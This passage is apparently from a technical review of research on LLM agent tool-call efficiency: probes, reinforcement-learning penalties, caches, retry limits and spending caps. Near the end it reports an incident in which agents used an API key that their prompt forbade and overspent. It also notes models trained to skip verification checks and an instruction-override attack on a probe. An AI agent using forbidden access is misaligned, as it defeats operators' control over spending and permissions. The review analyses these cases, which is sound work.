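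In the three environments with chained steps, the probe increased the number of calls the Llama models made. Llama-3.3-70B had been making too few, so its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 80.3% when the probe raised its calls from 985 to 1,789. On the same tasks, Qwen3-4B made 75% fewer calls with the probe, and its accuracy rose from 82.1% to 85.3%. The sparing instruction did nearly as well for Qwen3-4B on these tasks, with 83.6% accuracy and 95% fewer calls, although it had done badly on the single-step tasks.

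### Real questions and a mandatory search

Sun and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on six sets of factual questions used with Search-o1, a system for models that search as they reason. The largest cut in searches was 56%, on 2WikiMultihopQA, where accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. That gain is seven more correct answers out of 250. It came at the best of five thresholds, which the researchers picked using the test questions. On Natural Questions, the probe cut searches by only 6%, and accuracy fell from 44.8% to 42.0%.

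Much of the 56% cut was possible without a probe. Telling the model that it had to use a tool lowered searches on the same questions by 53%, from 670 to 312, with accuracy almost unchanged at 36.0%. By default, the model made nearly three searches per question. With the probe at a threshold of 0.1, which recommends searching for all but the most familiar questions, it made 337 searches in total. The model therefore seems to have saved searches mostly by repeating fewer of them, and to have skipped searching on only a few questions.

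### Do models "already know"?

The title of Sun and colleagues' paper goes beyond claiming that the probe is useful. A high AUROC shows that the hidden state contains information predictive of failure, but that information may be about the question rather than the model's own ability. For example, multiplying numbers in the billions is hard for any language model, so a probe could predict failure by learning to recognise long numbers and unfamiliar names.

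The probes still score between 0.83 and 0.96 within each difficulty level, so they do more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. But each level mixes 15 environments, and a model might fail nearly every task in one and solve nearly every task in another. A probe could then score well just by recognising the type of task.

As a control, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe for Qwen3-4B only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. At about 0.46 calls per task, accuracy was 82.2% with this probe and 84.8% with the original. Information about the model's own failures seems to have added a few points, though the original probe also had 900 training examples and the control had 600. They acknowledge that the result does not rule out surface cues. It would be more informative to train a probe on a different model's hidden states to predict Qwen's failures. If it predicted them equally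 well, the information would come from the question and not from anything specific to Qwen.

The test on unseen environments is also weaker than it sounds, because the researchers trained the probe on three of the five environments in each category and tested it on all five. As a result, 60% of the test tasks were of a type it had already seen. The Search-o1 questions provide better evidence. The When2Tool probe scored between 0.68 and 0.80 on them without retraining, so some of what it learned carries over to ordinary factual questions, but it predicts the need for a tool much less accurately there.

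A good deal of the probe's information can also be obtained by asking the model. One comparison controller asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve the task without tools and used the probability of the answer "No" in place of the probe's score. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 87.1% with this controller and 90.4% with the probe, which was trained on 900 labelled examples that the other controller did not need.

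A little fine-tuning reduced tool calls in only one of the three models that Sun and colleagues trained, though it might be expected to help if a model already encodes when it needs a tool. The training examples were worked solutions that used a tool only where the model had failed without one. Calls by Qwen3-1.7B fell from 2,709 to 2,211, and accuracy rose by two to three points across the three models. With 6,000 examples instead of 900, Qwen3-4B made slightly more calls than before training. The researchers note that other training methods might do better. Reinforcement learning, for example, can penalize each call.

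### Between the information and the call

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim with a stricter definition of need. A model needed the tool unless it answered correctly in all ten attempts without it. The four models made the wrong decision about whether to use the tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems. Probes predicted need well on most of these problems but less well on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions whose wording gives little hint of their difficulty. This fits the suspicion that probes rely partly on surface cues.

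Llama-3.1-8B failed to make a needed call on 30.1% of the arithmetic problems and made a needless call on 8.4%. Qwen3-8B made needless calls on 38.2% and missed needed ones on 3.5%. For both models, most wrong decisions were on questions where the probe had correctly predicted whether a call was needed. Cheng and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap", where "knowing" means only that a probe trained on the right labels can find the information. The model may still have no way to use it.

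The probe then forced or blocked each call. Wrong decisions by Qwen3-8B on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, but the model needed the calculator on only about 14% of the problems, so blocking every call would have achieved most of that reduction. For Llama-3.1-8B, wrong decisions fell from 37.8% to 14.8%, while blocking every call would have left them at about 41%, so the probe was clearly useful in that case. These figures measure whether the calls matched the need, and the study does not report how accurate the final answers were.

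Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found that the wording of the prompt partly explains why a model makes a call when its hidden state suggests it doesn't need one. In some requests, changing a single verb, such as "write" to "discuss", made Qwen3-8B answer in text instead of calling a tool. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for the two versions to get a vector, which they could add to produce a call or subtract to prevent one. This worked on all the coding requests they had held back for testing, and similar vectors controlled calls in six other models, though less reliably in some.

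The tendency to call tools came mainly from the part of the prompt that shows how to format a call. With the full prompt, the probability of a call on a neutrally worded request was 0.85. Without the format instructions, it was almost zero. With only those instructions, it was close to 1 even when the user asked for a discussion, although requests for analysis normally suppress calls. Gong and colleagues did not test whether the calls were correct or necessary, but their results suggest how a model could tend to call a tool regardless of what it can do alone.

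### Where the method can be used

Like other probes, Probe-and-Prefill needs access to the model's hidden state, which can be hard to get even with open models. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that vLLM, a program for running models quickly, provided only the last layer's hidden states at the time. Sun and colleagues' probe reads every layer, although a version that read only the last one still had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93.

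When2Tool's tasks are mostly synthetic, and its tools, like the search and calculator in Wu and colleagues' experiments, change nothing outside the test. The method's definition of need would not be safe to use with tools that do make outside changes. A model can't delete a folder without a tool, so every deletion request would count as needing one. The probe would then recommend the call even if the agent had picked the wrong folder.

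*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari, 2026) tests probes trained on ordinary runs to detect incorrect tool actions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Under an attack that overrode the system's instructions, three simpler measures of the model's uncertainty detected incorrect actions better than the probes did.

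## Training agents to make fewer calls

Developers can use a probe to steer a model's decisions without changing the model, or they can train the model itself to decide better when to call. The trained agent then needs no extra software to make those decisions. Several research groups have tried this with reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues, for example, subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each call. It is hard to design a reward that discourages needless calls without also discouraging necessary ones.

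### Scoring attempts against each other

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has a model attempt the same task several times, often 8 or 16. Software scores each attempt, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

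The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread. If every attempt at a task earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

The simplest way to discourage calls is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and a group has four attempts. The table compares a small penalty with a large one.

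| Attempt | Reward, penalty 0.01 | Advantage | Reward, penalty 0.4 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no calls | 1.00 | +0.61 | 1.0 | +1.36 |
| Correct, one call | 0.99 | +0.58 | 0.6 | +0.52 |
| Correct, three calls | 0.97 | +0.54 | −0.2 | −1.15 |
| Wrong, no calls | 0.00 | −1.73 | 0.0 | −0.73 |

With the small penalty, training reinforces the three correct attempts almost equally, because the reward gap between right and wrong answers is much larger than the differences from the number of calls. With the large penalty, the correct attempt with three calls scores lower than the wrong answer. On a task that needs three calls, the model would learn to guess.

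A small penalty can also have a large effect. If the wrong attempt were missing from the group, the remaining attempts would differ only in their number of calls, and dividing by the standard deviation would magnify that difference. The three correct attempts would then have advantages of +1.07, +0.27 and −1.34, however small the penalty. The penalty's strength therefore depends on how many attempts succeed, which the developer does not control.

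### OTC-PO: multiplying instead of subtracting

*Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposed OTC-PO (Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization), which multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a tool reward between 0 and 1. A wrong answer gets no reward, however few calls the model made. When the researchers added the two rewards instead, the model increased its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

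In the GRPO version, the tool reward compares m, the number of calls in the attempt, with n, the fewest calls in any correct attempt at that question so far:

- If m equals n, the tool reward is 1.
- If n is 0 and m is higher, it is cos(πm / (2m + c)), where c is a constant that makes the penalty milder as it grows.
- If n is above 0, it is sin(πm / (m + n)).

With c set to 4, as in the search experiments, the four attempts in the example would earn 1, 0.87, 0.59 and 0. A second version uses PPO, an older training method. PPO has only one attempt per question at each step, so this version applies the cosine formula throughout.

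The researchers compared OTC-PO with Search-R1, which trains a model to search but rewards it only for correct answers. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, followed by the average number of searches.

| Test | Search-R1 | OTC-PO with PPO | OTC-PO with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.9 / 3.28 | 44.6 / 1.04 | 44.4 / 0.99 |
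| HotpotQA | 38.0 / 3.74 | 38.3 / 1.46 | 36.6 / 1.01 |
| TriviaQA | 59.6 / 3.35 | 62.3 / 1.07 | 59.7 / 0.43 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 32.6 / 4.12 | 36.3 / 1.87 | 31.1 / 0.94 |
| Bamboogle | 37.5 / 3.64 | 39.1 / 1.83 | 25.0 / 0.78 |

The PPO version cut searches on Natural Questions from 3.28 to 1.04, the 68.3% reduction that the paper's abstract highlights. There was almost no loss of accuracy, so most of the missing searches were probably unnecessary. Some of the reduction may have come from a new prompt instruction to call tools only when necessary, though Sun and colleagues found that such wording had little effect on other models.

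The GRPO version cut searches further but lost a third of its correct answers on Bamboogle, whose questions each require two facts. Wang and colleagues also report "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. It roughly tripled on Bamboogle, from 0.10 to 0.32, despite the drop in correct answers. Because this measure rises without limit as calls approach zero, a model that had almost stopped using tools could score very well on it.

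Preliminary results with a Python tool show a similar loss. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per question, and its accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%, a difference of two questions out of 30. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports a 14.2% drop in exact-match accuracy for OTC-PO in a test that allowed one call per question.

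The formula itself can reward a less accurate strategy for making fewer calls. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time from memory and 90% of the time after one search. Once a correct attempt without calls has set n to 0, answering from memory earns an average reward of 0.80, while searching earns 0.90 × 0.87, or 0.78. Training would then push the model to answer from memory, which is ten percentage points less accurate.

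### HDPO: comparing only correct attempts

In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) present Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO), a method that keeps accuracy and tool use separate until the last step of training. They used it to train Metis, an eight-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. Metis can run Python code, search the web for text and search for images.

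HDPO calculates two advantages for each attempt. The accuracy advantage is the ordinary GRPO one, based on a reward that is 90% for a correct answer and 10% for the right format. The tool reward for an attempt with T calls is

1 / (T + 1) if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.

The tool advantage uses the same formula as before, but with the average and standard deviation of only the correct attempts. It is zero for a wrong attempt and for every attempt in a group with fewer than two correct answers. The table shows the tool advantage for each of the four attempts, and what it would be if the average included the wrong one.

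| Attempt | Tool reward | Advantage among correct attempts | Advantage among all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no calls | 1 | +1.34 | +1.52 |
| Correct, one call | 0.5 | −0.27 | +0.17 |
| Correct, three calls | 0.25 | −1.07 | −0.51 |
| Wrong, no calls | 0 | 0 | −1.18 |

In the last column, the wrong attempt lowers the average, so the attempt with one call gets a positive value even though another attempt reached the same answer with no calls. Comparing only correct attempts removes this error.

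Training then adds the two signals, with a weight of 1 for accuracy and 0.15 for tool use. If all four attempts follow the format, the correct ones each have an accuracy advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. The weighted totals are about +0.78, +0.54, +0.42 and −1.73. The correct attempt with three calls is still reinforced, but less strongly. Early in training, when few attempts succeed, the tool signal is mostly absent, so the model learns to solve tasks first and to make fewer calls later.

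The method ignores how many calls a task needs. If two correct attempts use nine and ten calls, their tool advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if they had used zero and one. An extra step in a long investigation therefore counts as much as a lookup on a trivial question.

### The fall from 98% to 2%

According to the paper's abstract, Metis reduces tool calls "from 98% to 2%". The introduction attributes the 98% to standard GRPO, which here means the same training without the tool signal. Neither passage names a benchmark, and the tables report accuracy but no call rates, so readers can't tell which questions or which of the three tools the figures cover.

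The accuracy results are clearer. The table compares the original model with versions trained using different weights for the tool signal, where a weight of 0 is standard GRPO. The first three tests cover details in images, CharXiv covers reasoning about charts, and MathVista covers maths problems with pictures.

| Test | Original model | Weight 0 | Weight 0.10 | Weight 0.15 (Metis) | Weight 0.20 |
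|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | 86.4% | 88.7% | 88.0% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| HRBench-4K | 78.9% | 81.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| HRBench-8K | 74.6% | 79.2% | 81.0% | 82.0% | 80.5% |
| CharXiv | 46.3% | 51.0% | 52.7% | 54.1% | 51.5% |
| MathVista | 76.3% | 76.9% | 77.4% | 78.0% | 77.2% |

Metis was 1.1 to 3.1 points more accurate than the model trained with standard GRPO. Yan and colleagues attribute this to removing redundant calls that had disturbed the model's reasoning. If they are right, Metis makes fewer degrading calls. They also attribute gains on difficult images and charts to effective image cropping. Metis crops images by calling Python, so if the 2% rate applies to those tests, cropping can explain little of the improvement.

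Accuracy fell on all five tests when the weight rose from 0.15 to 0.20, which suggests that the stronger signal had started to train the model to skip useful calls. The best weight's results may be partly due to chance, since the next lower and next higher weights both did worse than standard GRPO on V* Bench. The ablation also doesn't include a model trained with a single mixed reward, so it does not show that separating the two signals works better than combining them with a well-chosen penalty.

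A larger gap is that none of the benchmarks in the tables focuses on web search, although 36% of the prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage did. The paper gives examples of Metis searching when it should, such as to look up the width of a chamber in the tomb of Cyrus the Great, but a few examples can't show how often it fails to search when needed.

### EAPO: easing the penalty on hard questions

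After ordinary training with tools, a model may use them in nearly every attempt, so there is no evidence of whether it could have succeeded without them. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with EAPO (Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization), which switches the tools off for at least two attempts in each group of 16.

They also scale the penalty by difficulty. Let d be the share of attempts in the group that were wrong, c the number of calls in one attempt, and c_min the fewest calls in any correct attempt. The reward is multiplied by

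d + (1 − d) × exp(−(c − c_min)).

Suppose c_min is 0 and a correct attempt made two calls. The attempt keeps 24% of its reward if the question is easy, with 14 of the 16 attempts correct, and 89% if only two were correct. Separately, EAPO gives more weight to words the model was unsure of in correct attempts, to help the model learn.

Across nine tests of maths and factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B made 18.3% fewer calls when trained with EAPO than with standard GRPO, and its average score was higher, at about 58 compared with 54. The whole reduction came from the factual questions, where searches fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per question. On the maths tests, calls rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99.

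The model trained with EAPO still made 1.01 calls per question on GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems. The original model could solve 90.2% of these problems without tools, so most of those calls were probably needless. EAPO seems to have taught the model to search less often within a question, but not to recognise when it needed no tool. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks concentrate on hard problems and that measuring overuse would require problems ranging from easy to hard.

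### CARE-PO: a budget fixed in advance

EAPO and the GRPO version of OTC-PO both measure each attempt against the fewest calls the model has needed, so the standard gets stricter as the model makes fewer calls. In CARE-PO, Ye and colleagues set a *reference budget* for each task before training and never change it.

The budget comes from a stored record of an agent completing the task. A judge model reduces the record to the shortest chain of essential steps, and the length of the chain becomes the budget. The judge also lists the facts the agent had to find. A second prompt checks that each step follows from the question or an earlier result, and the budget goes up if it proves too tight. The records for the 300 training tasks contained 7 to 12 calls, and the budgets were 3 to 5 calls.

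During training, the cost u of an attempt is

u = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + (1 − coverage).

A repeated call is one with the same tool and the same arguments as an earlier call, so it counts twice. Coverage is the share of the listed facts that appear in the results the attempt obtained. Missing half of them costs as much as spending half the budget. The reward is

value × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u))].

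The value is 1 for a correct answer. A wrong answer gets partial credit in proportion to its coverage, up to 0.30. Because tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, the expression in brackets stays between 0.5 and 1.5. A wrong answer can therefore earn at most 0.45, and a correct one always earns more.

γ controls the penalty for making a call. It is 1.5 if the prompt contains a low-effort tag, about 0.67 with a high-effort tag and 1 with no tag. Training mixes all three kinds of prompt, so a single model learns to respond to the tag, and the user can choose a setting for each request. Around the reference budget, the penalty for a call is 2.25 times as large at low effort as at high effort. The table works through a task with a budget of four calls.

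| Attempt | Cost u | Reward, low effort | Reward, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, two calls, all facts found | 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| Correct, four calls, all facts found | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct, eight calls, all facts found | 2 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| The same, but two of the eight are repeats | 2.5 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Correct, no calls | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, no calls | 1 | 0 | 0 |

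A correct guess without calls earns no more than an attempt that used its whole call budget, whereas under OTC-PO it would earn the highest possible reward and lower the call count against which every later attempt is judged. But this protection against lucky guesses can also favour needless lookups, because a model that knows the answer earns 1.00 for giving it directly and 1.32 for looking it up in two calls at low effort. This matters little for research tasks like those in the training set, but it makes the reward unsuited to simple questions.

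### Results by model size

Ye and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models and tested them on 165 GAIA questions, running each test three times. Each cell in the table gives the success rate and the average number of calls. The OTC-PO results come from their reimplementation.

| Model | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5% / 8.27 | 28.1% / 4.14 | 31.9% / 5.01 | 31.9% / 7.60 |
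| 9B | 40.2% / 8.26 | 40.6% / 5.01 | 39.8% / 3.42 | 43.8% / 4.44 |
| 27B | 51.3% / 10.66 | 52.1% / 5.57 | 57.4% / 5.20 | 54.7% / 6.12 |

CARE-PO cut calls at every model size, and success rose in five of the six cases. The 9B model at low effort made 58.6% fewer calls and read 67% fewer tokens, with no detectable change in success.

The high-effort setting was meant to increase success through more calls, but it did so only for the 9B model. The 4B model succeeded equally often at both settings, and the 27B model succeeded more often at low effort.

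The study also has no comparison model trained with GRPO for correct answers alone, so some of the improvement may come from practice at the tasks, which could teach a model to finish more often even without a penalty for calls. The low-effort tag alone does not explain the results, since adding it to the untrained 9B model's prompt reduced calls only to 7.01 and lowered success to 37.0%.

More than half of the 9B model's reduction in calls at low effort came from runs that had reached the 20-call limit, most of which were unsuccessful. The share of runs that reached the limit fell from 15.6% to 1.4%. The model also made 57.5% fewer calls on the 37 questions that it answered correctly in every run both before and after training.

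The results were worse on four sets of factual questions that Ye and colleagues kept out of training. Most of these questions need only two lookups, so there are few calls to cut. At low effort, the 9B model made 23% as many calls as before training, and its success rate fell on all four sets. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort, while OTC-PO reached 70.6%. OTC-PO also had the best score among the 9B models on all four sets by the paper's combined measure, which multiplies success rate by the share of the 20-call limit left unused.

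The 27B model's success did not change significantly at either setting, and the 4B model's rose significantly on three of the four sets at high effort. The same reward thus removed mostly wasteful calls from these two models, but too many necessary calls from the 9B model. Testing the 9B model only on GAIA would not have revealed this problem.

### Collapse to no calls at all

Chen and colleagues warn that a strong penalty early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether. Ye and colleagues observed this when they trained the 27B model with OTC-PO. After 300 steps, the model averaged 0.01 calls per attempt. A longer run ended the same way, and success on the training tasks also fell. The 27B results for OTC-PO in the table come from a version saved before the collapse.

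GRPO makes the collapse hard to reverse. Once no attempt in a group makes a call, the group contains no evidence that a call would have helped. OTC-PO adds to the risk because its standard can only get stricter. One lucky correct answer without calls permanently sets n to 0 for that question.

CARE-PO counters this by adding the stored record of a successful run to each group of eight attempts. The record usually scores below average because it contains so many calls, and training then ignores it. When most of the model's own attempts fail, the record scores above average, and training on it makes the model more likely to make calls again. If no attempt gathers evidence, the record also raises the average, so wrong answers without calls get a negative advantage.

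In the last fifth of training, at most 2.22% of attempts at any model size made no call. In the longer comparison at 27B, CARE-PO levelled off at about three calls per attempt. For both methods, Ye and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model. OTC-PO did not collapse in the two smaller models, so it might have remained stable in the large one with a different learning rate.

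A low call rate can mean that a model has learned to skip unnecessary calls, or that it has largely stopped using the tool even when it needs it. A rate of 2% would be ideal on questions the model can answer from a picture, but far too low on questions about yesterday's news. To tell which has happened, experimenters need tasks that are impossible without the tool.

### Whether fewer calls mean fewer checks

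All these rewards count a check that confirms a correct answer as waste, because it adds a call without changing anything the software grades. The models' instructions reinforce this. The prompt for Metis tells it not to verify answers routinely, and CARE-PO's low-effort tag tells the model to stop as soon as it has enough evidence.

The untrained 27B model made 15 calls on the GAIA question about a trial. The trained model answered it correctly with three calls at low effort and with seven at high effort. The four extra calls were two searches that confirmed the trial's identifier and two Python runs that confirmed the figure in the answer. At low effort, the model made only one confirming search. The missing checks made no difference here, but they would have mattered if the first page had been wrong.

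Ye and colleagues also had a judge model label the calls that the 9B model stopped making at low effort. It classed 58% as repeats, 20% as adding no new information and 21% as necessary. The second label includes repeated confirmation of a settled fact, so some of that 20% were checks too. Success on GAIA stayed about the same, perhaps because the model no longer ran into the 20-call limit, which made up for the necessary calls it dropped.

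Other evidence suggests that a fall in calls can reflect better preparation. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports that the strongest agents in its experiments reasoned longer before acting and made fewer calls than weaker agents. More than 70% of the strongest agents' calls succeeded, but this figure measures whether the calls ran correctly, not whether the agents checked their answers.

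The loss of an occasional useful check would be hard to detect on benchmarks of this size. If checking corrected one answer in 50, dropping it would lower the success rate by two points, which is less than the standard deviation of 2.3 points in the 9B model's success rate at low effort over three GAIA runs.

The harm from skipping a check also depends on what the agent does next. In these experiments the tools only searched, read files and pages, or ran code in isolation, so an unchecked mistake led to one wrong answer. All four methods penalize every call equally, whatever it does, so a file-managing agent trained this way would get a higher reward for deleting the right folder without listing its contents than for listing them first.

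## Caches, budgets and cut-offs outside the model

Training an agent to make fewer calls requires access to the model and a large set of practice tasks. A company that rents a model through an API may have neither, but it usually controls the software that runs the agent's calls. That software can return a stored result, reject a malformed request or end a run that has become too expensive, whichever model the company uses.

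### A looping agent and five safeguards

Suppose an online shop has an agent look up the current prices of 30 parts in a supplier's database and copy each price to the shop's website. Several things go wrong, and each calls for a different safeguard. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends most of these safeguards in *Implement intelligent caching and failure handling for tool results*, which describes engineering practice but gives no measurements.

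An agent might request a price from a supplier using a part's name when the tool's schema requires a part number. *Argument validation* checks each call against the schema. It rejects this one before it reaches the supplier and sends the model an error message so that it can correct the request. This avoids the supplier's fee, but the model has still used a turn. Validation doesn't catch a well-formed request for the wrong part, and it blocks correct requests if the supplier adopts a new numbering system and nobody updates the schema.

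The agent then asks again for prices it already has. A *cache* stores earlier results and returns them without running the tool. The simplest kind reuses a result only when the arguments are identical, so it doesn't help when the agent words the same request differently. AWS suggests adding a semantic cache, which converts each request's arguments into a list of numbers representing their meaning and reuses an earlier result if its list is similar enough. But requests for a 20 mm bolt and a 25 mm bolt may produce nearly the same list, and the shop would then publish the wrong price.

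Even an exact match returns a stale price if the supplier has changed the price since the result was stored. AWS recommends setting an expiry time that suits the data, such as minutes for the weather and hours or days for reference material, and deleting a stored result as soon as its source changes. Some calls shouldn't go through a cache. If the agent asks whether a supplier's export is ready, a stored "not yet" could keep it asking until the entry expires. A request to change a price has to run every time, because returning a stored success message doesn't change the price on the website. A cache shared between users could also pass one customer's data to another.

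Next, the entry for part 17 refers the agent to part 18, whose entry refers it back to part 17, and the agent keeps looking up the two in turn. The cache stops the repeated calls from reaching the supplier, but the model still has to process every turn. A *repeat detector* counts similar calls and, after a set number, warns the model or ends the run. *AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2026) includes experiments with an agent that has a mild version. After three identical results in a row, the model reviews its errors and adds a note to its memory. That rule would miss this loop, because the results alternate. A rule that counts repeated calls would catch it, but would also stop an agent that reruns the same software tests after each edit. Comparing results as well as arguments would distinguish the two cases, but only after the call has run.

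When the supplier's service fails, retries can multiply. If the shop's software retries every failed call three times, and the model reacts to the errors by making the same call five times, the supplier gets 20 requests. A *retry limit* caps retries across the whole session. AWS also recommends waiting longer between attempts and cutting off a tool while its failure rate is high, with another tool as a substitute. The limit may end the task moments before the service recovers, and the substitute may have different prices. If an order goes through but its confirmation gets lost, a retry will buy the same stock again.

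Finally, the agent starts searching the web for reviews of each part. These calls are valid, new and successful, so none of the other safeguards stops them. A *spending cap* ends the run once it has used a set amount of money, tokens or calls, whatever the cause. This means it can stop an agent with a long job as well as a runaway one. If it stops the agent after part 18, the website has 18 new prices and 12 old ones. The shop could avoid this by having the agent collect all 30 prices first and then publish them together.

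### Two overspending incidents

The Production Agent's *The budget gate is the seatbelt*, a newsletter post by someone who runs 15 agents, describes a cap that stopped a loop at night. An agent kept calling the same retrieval tool without triggering an error or alert. Each call cost slightly more than the last, as expected with a growing context. The agent reached its cap after 40 minutes, and the author believes it would otherwise have run until morning.

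Improvado, a marketing-data company, reports that its own agents spent $1,768 in one night, without any loop, using an API key that their prompt had told them not to touch. After hitting an obstacle, one agent found the working key in its local environment and carried on. A cap on the permitted key alone would not have limited this spending. The prompt instruction failed to restrain the agents, just as stated budgets failed to restrain models in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Both accounts come only from the people who ran the agents.

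Microsoft points out that most cost controls apply to one model request at a time, while a single run can include retries, a growing context, additional agents and work handed to a second service. A run can therefore be expensive even if each request costs little. The provider's bill arrives too late to limit the spending, so the software has to add up the run's cost while the agent is still working.

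### What a tight cap costs

A cap limits spending, but it may also stop runs that were about to succeed. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* tests this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which ask an agent to fix real software bugs. The agent used Gemini 3 Flash and was capped at 50, 60 or 70 calls per task. Some runs also used the paper's Budget Tracker, which shows the agent how many calls it has left. The last column of the table is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks solved.

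| Cap | Tracker | Tasks solved | Calls per task | Token cost per task | Token cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 36.8% | 46.0 | 18.50¢ | 50.3¢ |
| 60 | No | 53.2% | 50.7 | 20.40¢ | 38.3¢ |
| 70 | No | 63.0% | 53.6 | 21.59¢ | 34.3¢ |
| 50 | Yes | 55.4% | 45.7 | 18.88¢ | 34.1¢ |
| 70 | Yes | 70.0% | 55.1 | 23.31¢ | 33.3¢ |

Without the tracker, lowering the cap from 70 to 50 saved about three cents per task, but the agent solved 184 tasks instead of 315, so each solved task cost nearly 50% more. The agent had no running count of its calls, so it presumably often reached the cap with a repair unfinished. With the tracker, it made almost the same number of calls under the cap of 50 but solved 277 tasks. The tracker reduced waste in the sense that more of the calls led to a working repair.

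Caps did much less harm in web search. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online, lowering Gemini 2.5 Flash's cap from 100 searches to 30 reduced its average number of searches from 29.9 to 22.8 and its accuracy from 10.0% to 9.0%. The lower cap cut off 42.8% of runs, but most of these would probably have failed anyway, much like the runs that reached the 20-call limit in the CARE-PO study. A developer can't tell from the cap alone whether it will stop hopeless searches or nearly finished repairs.

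The paper also reports results on BrowseComp for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the tracker and a cap of 10, and without the tracker and a cap of 100. Accuracy was similar, but the run with the tracker made 40.4% fewer searches and cost 31.3% less. The lower cap produced the saving, and the tracker kept accuracy from falling. With both caps at 10, the model with the tracker made slightly more searches (8.5 compared with 7.9), cost 31% more and answered 12.8% of the questions correctly instead of 10.3%.

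Some agents stop too early, and the paper's larger system, BATS, also addresses this. BATS plans its searches around the remaining budget. When it has an answer, it checks each condition in the question against the evidence, then accepts the answer, keeps investigating or tries a different approach. With up to 100 uses of each tool, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%, partly by starting new attempts after it had found an answer. Accuracy was 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its check and 15.4% without the check, so checking answers was useful here.

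### Scoring each step before taking it

Caps and retry limits act only after a run has gone wrong. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, propose a controller that compares the agent's options before every step. The agent can answer, search, call another tool, check its work or stop. Each option a gets a score of

U(a) = gain − λ₁ × step cost − λ₂ × uncertainty − λ₃ × redundancy,

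and the controller chooses the highest. The model itself estimates the expected gain and its uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1. Redundancy measures how closely the option repeats earlier steps. The three weights λ let an operator make the agent thriftier or more thorough without retraining it.

Suppose all three weights are 0.5. Another search has an expected gain of 0.6, a step cost of 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.3 and a redundancy of 0.8, because it nearly repeats the last one. Its score is 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.15 − 0.4 = −0.05. Answering now has an expected gain of only 0.4, but its step cost is 0.1, its uncertainty is the same and it has no redundancy. It scores 0.2, so the agent answers.

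Liu and colleagues tested the controller with one search tool on 200 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining several facts. They compared it with ReAct, the ordinary loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer, from 0 to 1.

| Method | F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
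| No search | 0.072 | 93 |
| One fixed search | 0.163 | 451 |
| ReAct | 0.266 | 547 |
| Controller | 0.236 | 1,294 |
| Controller that also detects reworded repeats | 0.237 | 1,157 |

The controller gave worse answers than ReAct, used more than twice as many tokens and took twice as long. Much of the extra token use and time probably comes from asking the model to estimate gain and uncertainty at every step. The 10.6% token saving in the paper's abstract compares two versions of the controller, shown in the last two rows. Detecting reworded repeats cut searches from 1.56 to 1.40 per question, but the comparisons made the run 18% slower. The paper's count of redundant searches hardly changed (0.44 and 0.43), so the removed searches may not have been repeats.

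The model's estimates also predicted answer quality poorly. Expected gain had a correlation of only 0.15 with the quality of the final answer, and uncertainty had almost none. This fits the earlier finding that a call's benefit is hard to predict. Liu and colleagues present the controller as a way for operators to see why an agent continued or stopped and to adjust its behavior, and don't claim that it is more accurate than ReAct. Scoring every step might be worthwhile where one tool call costs far more than the tokens needed to judge it, but the local search index in this test was cheap to use.

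### Better instructions and tool descriptions

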